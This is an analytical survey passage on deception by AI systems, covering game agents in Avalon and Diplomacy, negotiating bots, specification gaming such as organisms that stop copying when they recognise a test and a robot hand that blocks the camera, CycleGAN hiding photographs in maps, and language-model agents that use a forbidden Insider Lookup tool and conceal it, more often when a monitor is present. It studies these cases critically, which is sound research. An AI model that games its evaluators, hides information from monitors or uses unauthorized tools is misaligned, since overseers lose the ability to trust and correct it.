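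Players on both sides therefore have reasons to mislead. A Spy may let a mission succeed to gain trust. Merlin should steer the Resistance away from the Spies without making it obvious that he knows who they are.

Like DeepStack, DeepRole plans during play using CFR and neural networks. The researchers trained these networks without human games, using solutions to randomly generated situations and working backward from the end of the game. CFR isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium in games with more than two players, so the evidence that DeepRole plays well comes from its results.

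The program keeps track of the 60 possible ways to assign the roles. For each assignment ρ and public history of the game *h*, it computes

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) · possible(ρ, h) · Πᵢ πᵢ(h, ρ).

Here b(ρ) is the starting probability, which is the same for every assignment, and πᵢ(h, ρ) is the probability that player *i* would have acted as they did if ρ were true. The term possible(ρ, h) is 0 if the history rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise. For example, if a two-person mission fails, the two players can't both belong to the Resistance. The program needs this term because it calculates each player's probabilities separately, and either of the two, considered alone, could belong to the Resistance.

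Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon, and compared adding DeepRole or a person to a group of four.

| Fifth player | Other four players | Won as a Spy | Won in the Resistance | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 65.6% | 34.4% | 46.9% |
| Person | DeepRole | 57.8% | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepRole | People | 67.4% | 51.4% | 60.0% |
| Person | People | 59.7% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

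DeepRole's advantage is clear when the other four players are also DeepRole, since those results come from thousands of games. With four people, DeepRole played only 80 games, 43 of them as a Spy. Its win rate as a Spy has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, so it may be no better than people in that role. The people knew which players were programs and could chat with each other. DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages, so it could mislead them only through its proposals, votes and missions.

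DeepRole's win rates don't show how often it misled anyone, but one game that a player posted with commentary is more direct evidence of deception. The player, an ordinary member of the Resistance, had worked out who the Spies were and grew exasperated with a teammate who kept voting against missions that had no Spies on them. The Resistance won, and the teammate turned out to be Merlin, apparently played by DeepRole, who had known these missions were safe. Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as an attempt to seem ignorant. In another game, a person playing Merlin proposed missions without Spies so consistently that DeepRole, as the Assassin, identified him and won.

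Merlin's votes fit Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception quite well. A vote against a safe mission normally means that the voter doesn't know it is safe. An Assassin who draws that conclusion will guess someone else, and Merlin's team wins. Merlin knew the roles, so ignorance can't explain the votes. The votes were also risky, since repeated rejections can lose the game. However, this is a single game that a player chose to post, and a strategy with some randomness may produce odd votes for other reasons.

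DeepRole is also a better candidate for intentional deception than DeepNash or Ataraxos. It calculates the probabilities that an observer who saw only public events would assign to every player's role, including DeepRole's own. When evaluating a vote, it accounts for how the vote would change these probabilities. The observer is idealized, because it knows every player's strategy, but the probabilities still represent what others have reason to believe about DeepRole.

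Even if DeepRole creates false beliefs only as a means to winning, this may still be deception, since a human con artist also wants the money more than the victim's mistake. A more informative test would be to remove the Assassin's guess from the rules, retrain DeepRole, and count how often Merlin still votes against missions he knows are safe.

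## Negotiating agents: feigned interest, cheap talk and broken agreements

People mostly deceive each other with words, which DeepRole couldn't use. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech trained programs to bargain with people in English. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reported that these programs had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The programs began by imitating thousands of human conversations, so it is unclear how much of the deception they invented, though writers on AI often cite them as a case of a system inventing deception.

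### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and chat about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. Some items are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. When the chat ends, each player separately enters the agreed division, and both score zero if the entries differ. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

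The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average.

A neural network then learned to predict the words of both players in these conversations, given one player's values. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. When it talked to itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human data.

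Next came reinforcement learning. One copy of the network bargained with another copy that never changed. If the learning copy's score *r* was above its running average μ, training made the words it had used more likely, and otherwise less likely. Word number *t* in a conversation of *T* words received credit in proportion to

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ),  with γ = 0.95,

so a word 20 places from the end received about 36% as much credit as the last word. Training covered 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one update on the human conversations to keep the language recognizable. They kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both copies learned.

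The researchers also added planning. Before each message, the program drew ten candidate messages from its network, simulated five complete continuations of each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The network wrote both sides of these simulated conversations.

The researchers tested four versions against people, who believed they were talking to other people.

| Program | Program's average score | Person's average score | Conversations ending in a deal | Program's average score when there was a deal |
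|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing points works better than imitation, and with human partners it did in the deals that went through. Over all conversations, however, the version with both reinforcement learning and planning scored 4.6, about the same as imitation alone, because people walked away from it so often. Against the imitation program, the same version scored 8.3 to its partner's 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

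### Feigned interest in worthless books

The researchers' example of deception comes from the version with both reinforcement learning and planning. The program valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The program then asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The program scored 10 and the person 6.

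By asking for the books, the program suggested that it wanted them, so giving them up looked like a concession. A person who knew that the books were worthless to the program could have held out for one of the hats. That deal would have given the person 8 points and the program 5, still better for the program than no deal. So the false impression may have cost the person points, as Skyrms's definition of deception requires. But the program never stated what the books were worth to it. The only false statement in the conversation came from the person, for whom the ball was worth 2 points.

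Greed would explain the example just as well, since a program that opens by asking for nearly everything will also ask for worthless items and drop them when its partner refuses. Showing that the program was feigning interest would require evidence that asking for worthless items gets it better deals, and that reinforcement learning or planning made such requests more common. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they give no rate and no comparison with the imitation program or the human conversations.

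They do suggest why imitation would not produce deception. They describe people in the data as "generally honest", so a deceptive message should be unlikely under the imitation model even if it would earn a high reward. They mention this only in passing while explaining planning, and they don't report measuring honesty. Workers were instructed to try hard to get as many points as they could. Asking for more than one wants and then giving some of it up is also ordinary haggling and requires no lies, so a dataset of generally honest conversations could contain a lot of it.

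Planning could not take the program far from human language either, because all ten candidate messages came from a network trained on human conversations. Optimization changed which of these messages the program sent. Lewis and colleagues are right that the feint wasn't designed, since nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. But recorded human behavior, one of the four ways people can influence a system, was a major influence here, so this case is much weaker evidence than the poker programs that deception can arise without human examples.

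The same paper describes a stronger case, which the researchers treat as a language error. The program often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human data, messages beginning this way usually come at the end of a conversation, and partners rarely keep bargaining after them. A simulated partner that had learned this pattern would tend to accept whatever followed.

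If that is right, the behavior fits the functional definition well. "I agree" normally indicates acceptance. The program said it without having accepted, the simulated partner responded as if it had, and the program gained. People could read the rest of the message, and found the habit frustrating. Under this explanation, which the researchers didn't test, "I agree" got its meaning from the human data, and optimization produced a use of the phrase that depended on that meaning.

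The claim that the deception is intentional is harder to support. Lewis and colleagues point out that deceit requires hypothesizing what the other party believes. Their program predicts what its partner will write next, but it has no separate estimate of what the partner believes about the program's values.

### Bargaining without a shared language

A year later, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), a group at DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, used nearly the same task without the human conversations. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, two agents divided a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The researchers varied the limit at random between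 four and ten turns, because an agent that knew it had the last offer could demand nearly everything.

The agents had one or both of two communication channels. On the proposal channel, an agent showed its partner the exact division it was proposing, which was binding if the partner accepted. On the symbol channel, an agent sent strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and were not binding. If only the symbol channel was open, each agent still made proposals, but its partner had to accept or reject them without seeing them, so an agent could lie about what it was proposing.

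Selfish agents received the value of their own items as their reward, while "prosocial" agents received the sum of both agents' rewards. All agents learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, in about 64 million games per run. The researchers measured success as the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
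|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Selfish agents learned to bargain and divided the value about equally when they could see each other's proposals. When they could exchange only symbols, they did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Each proposed taking everything, and which one got it varied at random. Their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Prosocial agents that could exchange only symbols did best of all.

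A higher score doesn't prove that agents are communicating. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), distinguishes positive signaling, where messages carry information about the sender, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Lying requires both. Cao and colleagues tested for signaling by training a separate network to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time. For selfish agents, reading the messages raised this only to 21% for the agent that moved first and 25% for its partner. For prosocial agents, the figures were 26% and 81%, so the second agent was revealing its values and the first was mainly listening.

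The selfish agents had private information, a reason to mislead and a way to send messages without penalty, but they learned neither to lie nor to tell the truth. Because no agent had learned to send truthful messages, the agents receiving them had no reason to believe a lie.

Selfish agents could still take advantage of others. In a further experiment, one agent played against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. A selfish agent using only the symbol channel got 97% to 100% of the most it could earn from the prosocial members. A prosocial agent's reward includes whatever its partner receives, so it has little reason to refuse a greedy proposal. The selfish agent exploited this without telling its partners anything false, since the researchers identified only one setting in which agents used symbols to pass on information, and the single agent in that setting was prosocial.

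### What free messages can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information can be carried by cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both. They proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the messages can be. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.

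Suppose a charity's local branch needs an amount *m*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Head office wants to give the branch exactly what it needs, but the branch wants *b* more. Each side is worse off the further the grant is from the amount it wants. If head office believed exact requests, the branch would always ask for *b* more than it needs, so head office can't take exact requests at face value.

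The branch can still credibly report "low" or "high". Let *c* be the dividing line. Head office responds to "low" with the average of that range, c/2, and to "high" with (1 + c)/2. A branch that needs exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, which means that the grant it would like, c + b, is halfway between the two grants:

c + b = ½ · [ c/2 + (1 + c)/2 ],  so  c = ½ − 2b.

If *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. A branch that needs 0.29 wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low". Exaggerating would bring it too much money. If *b* is 0.05, messages can distinguish three ranges. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message can be believed, and head office gives 0.5 whatever the branch reports.

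The branch wants to exaggerate, but its messages in this equilibrium are vague rather than false. Head office knows exactly which needs "high" covers, because each side's strategy is a best response to the other's and, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, beliefs follow Bayes' rule where possible. Unlike a bluff in Kuhn's game, a message here never lowers the probability that head office assigns to the branch's true need, because a branch with a given need always sends the same message.

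MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that if both sides want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages carry no information. This is why a player can't bluff in Kuhn's game by announcing "I have a King". A bet works because it puts another chip at risk, and the player with the King can expect to profit from that risk often enough to make bets believable.

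Cao and colleagues say their selfish agents behaved as Crawford and Sobel predict, because no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem. In the example, the branch and head office want different things and can still communicate. The agents' interests in the negotiation game also partly align, since both lose if they fail to agree and both can gain by trading items they value differently. Partial communication may have been possible, but the agents didn't find it.

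Learning from scratch makes this harder because babbling is always an equilibrium. The symbols are random at first, so the listener gains nothing by paying attention to them, and the speaker gains nothing by making them informative while the listener ignores them. Agents that share a reward can escape if an accidental link between a symbol and a value helps them, because both then benefit from strengthening it. A selfish speaker has less reason to strengthen the link, since a partner that learns what the speaker values most can demand more in return.

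Even when agents develop a code, it can be hard to tell what would count as lying in it. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a pair of agents that learned to tell pictures of objects apart by sending symbols. Later experiments showed that such agents could communicate almost as well about images of random noise. Their symbols apparently referred to low-level visual differences rather than to objects such as dogs or cars. An observer who assumed a symbol meant "dog" might accuse an agent of lying when it was using the code correctly.

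### Why a lie needs a trusted signal

A message can mislead only if the listener has some reason to act on it. In poker, the reason is that some bets are honest. For the unrelated robots, it was that lights crowded around the food, until the robots learned to stay dark there. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had no such reason to act on each other's messages. People expect words to have their usual meanings, so imitating people gave Lewis and colleagues' programs both examples of bargaining tactics and signals that their partners already understood and often believed.

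The partner used in their training also couldn't become suspicious, because it was fixed. If a speaker misuses "I agree", a partner that keeps learning should eventually ignore the phrase, and the misuse will stop working. A fixed partner keeps responding as it did when speakers used the phrase honestly. Crawford and Sobel's theory assumes that receivers know the sender's strategy, which a fixed imitation of human negotiators does not.

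More recently, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series buy resources from a shared pool for private projects. If together they tried to buy more than the pool contained, both got nothing. Where their goals conflicted most, the models achieved 18.0% of the best joint reward without messages and 63.2% after exchanging up to five messages each. These messages were cheap talk too, but the models could use them from the start because they already shared a language.

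The comparison with Cao and colleagues' selfish agents is loose because the games differ and the penalty for overbuying gave the language models a strong reason to coordinate. The study does show that free messages can be useful between parties with conflicting goals when they start with a shared language. A shared language also makes lying possible, but the study didn't measure deception.

The rules can limit what kind of deception is available. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, describes two extremes. In one, people can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, called cheap talk, lying has no direct cost. Hanabi is close to the first because it bans false hints. Most real communication falls between the two, because liars can lose trust, face punishment or damage future deals. Cao and colleagues suspected that their selfish agents never used the symbols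 partly because lying had no such consequences. The agents didn't remember earlier games, so a partner that lied in one would face no penalty in the next.

### Agents that break agreements in Diplomacy

A later DeepMind study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), tested the effects of such penalties in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control a map of Europe. Players move their armies and fleets at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's, so players gain by making deals. Under the normal rules, the deals aren't binding.

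The Diplomacy agents did learn to play from people. Their networks first imitated moves from a dataset of human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers froze these networks and added negotiating algorithms they had written. The agents did not learn to negotiate from human messages, and exchanged only formal contracts about the next turn.

In one version, two players could agree on peace, which meant not attacking each other's units or territory. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves that both would make. Agents chose among these detailed contracts by simulating the next turn and applying the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes

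(d₁ − d₁⁰) · (d₂ − d₂⁰).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning the game with the deal, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. The product favors balanced deals, so a contract that raises each player's chance by 2 percentage points scores higher than one that raises one player's by 3.5 and the other's by 0.5, although the total gain is the same.

When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and agents that negotiated peace contracts won up to 56% more often. The researchers then made contracts breakable and added two kinds of agent that broke them. A Simple Deviator agreed to deals and then chose its moves as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would keep the deal, then chose between its best move that kept the contract and its best move that broke it, whichever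 had the higher estimated value. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

The researchers programmed both the contract-breaking and the honest agents' trust, so this result is not evidence that deception emerges from learning. It shows only that breaking promises is advantageous against partners that always believe them. It is also unclear whether the promises were lies. A Conditional Deviator negotiates exactly as an honest agent does and decides whether to keep the deal only when it chooses its move, so it doesn't plan to break the promise when it makes it. But its partner still acts on a false expectation of what it will do, and the Conditional Deviator takes advantage of that good faith when it calculates its move.

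### Punishing the agents that break them

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. A Binary Negotiator refuses any further deals with an agent that has broken one with it, for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the offender lose. If *i* is the Sanctioning Agent and *j* the offender, it chooses moves to maximize

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ,

where V is each player's estimated chance of winning. The researchers set α to 1, so that harming the offender counted as much as helping itself. For example, a move that lowers the Sanctioning Agent's own chance by 2 points and the offender's by 5 is worth making.

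Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, though they could still win more often when few players used this defense. Sanctioning was a stronger defense. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

Conditional Deviators break a deal whenever they expect even a slight gain, so they provoke punishment early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds one threshold and a measure of its partners' power to retaliate falls below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many combinations of thresholds, each over more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents, and looked for the highest win rate.

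| | Peace contracts | Contracts specifying exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it first broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it broke one | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Its win rate in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment turned an agent that gained by breaking its word into one that almost always kept it. The remaining advantage may not be real. An agent in a seven-player game wins roughly one game in seven, so after 40,000 games the standard error of its win rate is about 1.2% of the rate itself. A setting chosen as the best of many will also tend to look slightly better than it is. The Learned Deviator won about 53% of games with a broken contract, but this doesn't show that betrayal caused the wins, since the agent waited for positions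 in which its opponents were weak.

The "learning" consisted of choosing two thresholds. The program already included the option of breaking contracts, so the search could discover only when to use it. The researchers noticed that it settled on a strategy people also use in Diplomacy, keeping promises for most of the game and breaking one late, when the victim can do little about it. They think the game itself may explain the resemblance, because its rules make late betrayal effective for anyone. The agents were trained on human data, which makes this harder to establish than it would be for a program trained from scratch, although the search set the thresholds without human examples.

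The agents didn't learn to punish, either, because Kramár and colleagues built the punishment in. They then asked whether agents would have reason to keep it. Punishing an offender lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, and lowers it further as more agents break agreements, so an agent could sometimes do better if it stopped punishing. The researchers concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could gradually erode if such agents kept learning. They suggest having the same agents play each other over many games, or giving them reputations that carry over from one game to the next.

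## Optimized systems that mislead the evaluator

A system that learns from a score can gain by misleading an opponent or partner, or by misleading whatever produces the score. A poker program that bluffs misleads its opponents, but its score is still an accurate count of its chips. The systems in this section scored well because the test or person judging them received wrong or incomplete information about what they had done.

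### How a partial view rewards looking right

An evaluator usually measures only a proxy for what the designer wants. For example, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by artificial evolution, on a faulty sorting program. Their test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and 31 others, all collected from the researchers involved. In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched files containing the right answers. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors.

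Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set out the general problem in a form that they credit to Leon Lang and colleagues (2024). Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and J_obs(π) the score it receives from an evaluator who observes only part of what it does. The difference between them is the evaluation error, Δ(π):

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Δ(π).

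Training looks for the policy with the highest J_obs. Call that policy π̂, and call the truly best policy π*. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π*, rearranging gives

Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̂).

A worse policy can therefore outscore the best one only if the evaluator overrates it by more than the difference in their true values. Suppose the best policy is worth 7 points and receives 7. A policy worth 4 points will beat it if the evaluator overrates that policy by more than 3.

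The inequality describes the highest-scoring policy, but real training often ends with the first high-scoring policy it finds. Training can therefore produce an easily found trick even when an honest solution would score just as well. For example, returning an empty list is much easier than repairing a sorting program. Accidental errors in a score can help or hurt a system, but optimization keeps behavior that benefits from them, so the errors that affect the final system tend to raise its score.

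Some systems exploit a score without misleading anyone. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed along the ground over ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but some evolved tall, rigid bodies and simply fell over. The score measured their speed accurately but rewarded something Sims didn't want. The boat that went round in circles is similar. Both tricks would have worked even if the evaluator had known everything the systems did, unlike those of the digital organisms and the robot hand described below.

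### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so no score is needed to decide which ones survive. An organism can run its code faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to keep copying speed from improving at the same time.

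Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as he expected, but later began to rise.

Ofria found that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying. A mutant that did this could pass the test however fast it copied elsewhere, which would explain why copying speeds rose only after organisms could recognize the inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare the behavior to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

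Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test, and if it passed, it could copy faster than its ancestors in the normal environment. This was a weaker form of deception, because the organism behaved the same way in both environments and one short test was a poor measure of its usual speed. But selection still favored the randomness because an organism that always performed the task would have failed the test.

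Ofria eventually solved the problem by dropping the separate test, which organisms could recognize or pass by luck. He instead tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminated any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

People supplied the rules, the tasks and the test, but the organisms had no human behavior to copy and no human judge to please. The case is therefore very good evidence that deception can arise without human examples, though the short account omits copying speeds and the number of populations that evolved the trick. It is also one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, so it doesn't show how often such deception happens.

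### A hand in front of the camera

People can easily recognize some behavior, such as a backflip, that is hard to score with a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems on such tasks by asking people to compare video clips. The system starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the method assumes that

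probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ).

A clip whose total predicted reward is one point higher than another's should be preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to maximize the predicted reward. People judge less than 1% of what the system does, and the predictor scores the rest.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The paper itself doesn't include this example. OpenAI doesn't say how the researchers noticed the behavior, how many comparisons the training used, or how often it happened.

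A hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, so a rater would probably judge the two clips about equally good. The predictor would then learn to reward both equally, and the system would gain nothing from learning to grasp, which is harder. The contractors who rated clips for the paper's standard robotics tasks had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. Raters working this way would have had little chance to notice a missing grasp.

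Christiano and colleagues fixed some errors by continuing to ask for comparisons during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Raters who see such rallies can mark them down. More comparisons would not have helped with the hand, because raters looking through the same camera would have kept approving the same mistake. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the image so that raters could judge depth.

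Human judgment shaped this behavior throughout training, but the system had no recordings of people grasping objects or pretending to. OpenAI also links the problem to the raters, because the method is only as good as their sense of what looks correct.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style into another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without matching each photograph to its map. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two other networks were trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushed F and G to produce realistic images.

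Training also included a reconstruction test. It converted each image into the other style and back again, and penalized any difference from the original:

loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where *x* is a photograph and *y* is a map. The purpose of this test is to make F express the content of the photograph in the visible features of the map. But an ordinary map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of every tree, so it can't contain enough information to recover the photograph exactly.

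CycleGAN trained one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, to turn the maps back into photographs that matched the originals. F and G passed this test by storing the information missing from the map in a pattern too faint to notice. Chu and colleagues discovered this when they gave F a new photograph of a white roof with black dots. The roof was plain gray in F's map, but the dots reappeared in G's reconstruction. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with CycleGANs trained on other datasets. When the researchers increased the contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed fine patterns that real maps did not have.

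They then tested how fragile the information was. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifted neighboring pixels together, had little effect, so most of the information was in faint variations between neighboring pixels.

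G, the receiving network, had adapted too. Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any photograph by adding a faint signal to a map, and as training went on, a weaker signal was enough. The two networks had learned a code together because they shared the reconstruction penalty. Agents that shared a reward in the negotiation experiments also learned to communicate, but F and G did so inside an image that was supposed to show only a map.

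Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra image channel to hold the missing information, so that F wouldn't need to hide it in the picture. They left testing this idea to future work.

CycleGAN learned from photographs and human-made maps, but none of them showed it how to hide a photograph in a map. Imitation can't explain the hidden pattern, because the real maps didn't contain it.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

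None of the three reports gives any reason to think that the system represented what its evaluator believed. The organisms recognized a set of inputs, which is much simpler than knowing that someone was testing them. "Intentional deception" is therefore a poor description of all three cases.

The functional definition fits the organisms and the hand quite well. Fingers covering an object normally indicate a grasp, the rater responded as if the hand had grasped it, and the system earned reward from the mistake. Likewise, the test treated an organism that had stopped copying as a slow copier and let it live. Selection strengthened the organisms' behavior, and training strengthened the hand's, because of these effects.

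CycleGAN is a weaker example. The reconstruction test gave an accurate result, since the photograph was recovered. The networks that judged realism classified generated maps as real, but the designers wanted convincing maps, and if fooling those networks counted as deception, every successful image generator would be deceptive. Someone who took good reconstruction as proof that the map's visible features captured the photograph would be mistaken, but that mistake played no part in the training. The case is concealment at most, and Chu and colleagues put "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks.

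The organisms also behaved differently when they met the test's inputs, whereas the hand probably did not respond to its evaluator. If someone had moved the camera after training, the hand would presumably have kept hovering in the same place, and raters would have noticed the gap between it and the object. The training process had responded to the raters' blind spot, much as evolution, rather than the individual robot, responded to rivals in the Lausanne experiments.

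The word "deception" is useful because it indicates what needs fixing, though it arguably suggests a motive where there is only a faulty measurement. If an accurate score rewards the wrong behavior, the designer has to change the goal. Peter Krcah, for example, wanted simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and evolution produced creatures that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. If the evaluator has a false picture, however, the goal can stay the same and the evaluator needs better information. OpenAI still wanted a grasp and Ofria still wanted to remove fast copiers, but both changed how they checked.

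### Language-model agents with a forbidden shortcut

Li and colleagues tested whether the same pressure affects language models that use tools. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on three kinds of task. In each, they checked for misbehavior that the reward didn't directly measure.

In a question-answering task called SearchQA, the models could search the web and had to state their sources. They also had access to Insider Lookup, a tool that gave the correct answer, but according to its instructions, they weren't authorized to use it. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the models had to buy a product that matched a request, and the researchers added two forbidden tools that made this easier. In the role-playing task, the model had a private work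 log showing that it had done something wrong, such as leaving a security hole in a customer's code. The customer then asked what had happened.

The table compares the models before and after training for task success alone.

| Model | Questions on which it used Insider Lookup | Questions on which it used Insider Lookup and hid this | Forbidden tool calls per shopping task | Deception rate in role-play |
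|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 5.17 → 1.02 | 88.3% → 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 1.52 → 1.05 | 80.9% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 1.38 → 1.16 | 69.0% → 30.9% |

Li and colleagues' results don't support their claim that training drove deception to "nearly 100% for all tasks". Only the use of Insider Lookup, a forbidden tool, rose to that level, and using it isn't deceptive if the model reports it. The models hid their use of the tool in 5% to 15% of cases. In the shopping task, they made fewer forbidden calls after training, and in role-play the deception rate fell in two of the three models.

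Even the hidden lookups are doubtful examples of functional deception. The reward checked only the answer, so a model gained nothing by citing false sources. Before training, the models rarely used the tool, so they had almost nothing to hide. The clearest effect of the reward was that the models learned a shortcut it didn't penalize, as did the models in *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*.

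The study also doesn't directly test what happens when human raters have a partial view. The reward came from automatic scores in all three tasks. In role-play, the model that assigned the reward received the whole transcript, including the private log, though Li and colleagues argue that it may still have missed subtle omissions. Training with this reward raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B admitted its wrongdoing from 31% to 87%, while Gemma never confessed after training.

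Better evidence that the models learned to mislead an evaluator comes from the researchers' attempts to stop the misconduct. They added a monitor, a language model that read the full record and reduced the reward when it detected deception. One version gave only a verdict, and another had to quote evidence. Neither monitor learned during training. With Qwen3-4B, the share of questions on which the model used Insider Lookup and hid it rose from 7.4% without a monitor to 24.0% with the verdict monitor and 48.5% with the one that quoted evidence. In five of the six combinations of model and monitor, the model hid a larger share of its lookups than it did without a monitor. The exception was Gemma with the verdict monitor, which used the tool every time and almost always disclosed it. The differences for Qwen3-8B were small and could be due to chance.

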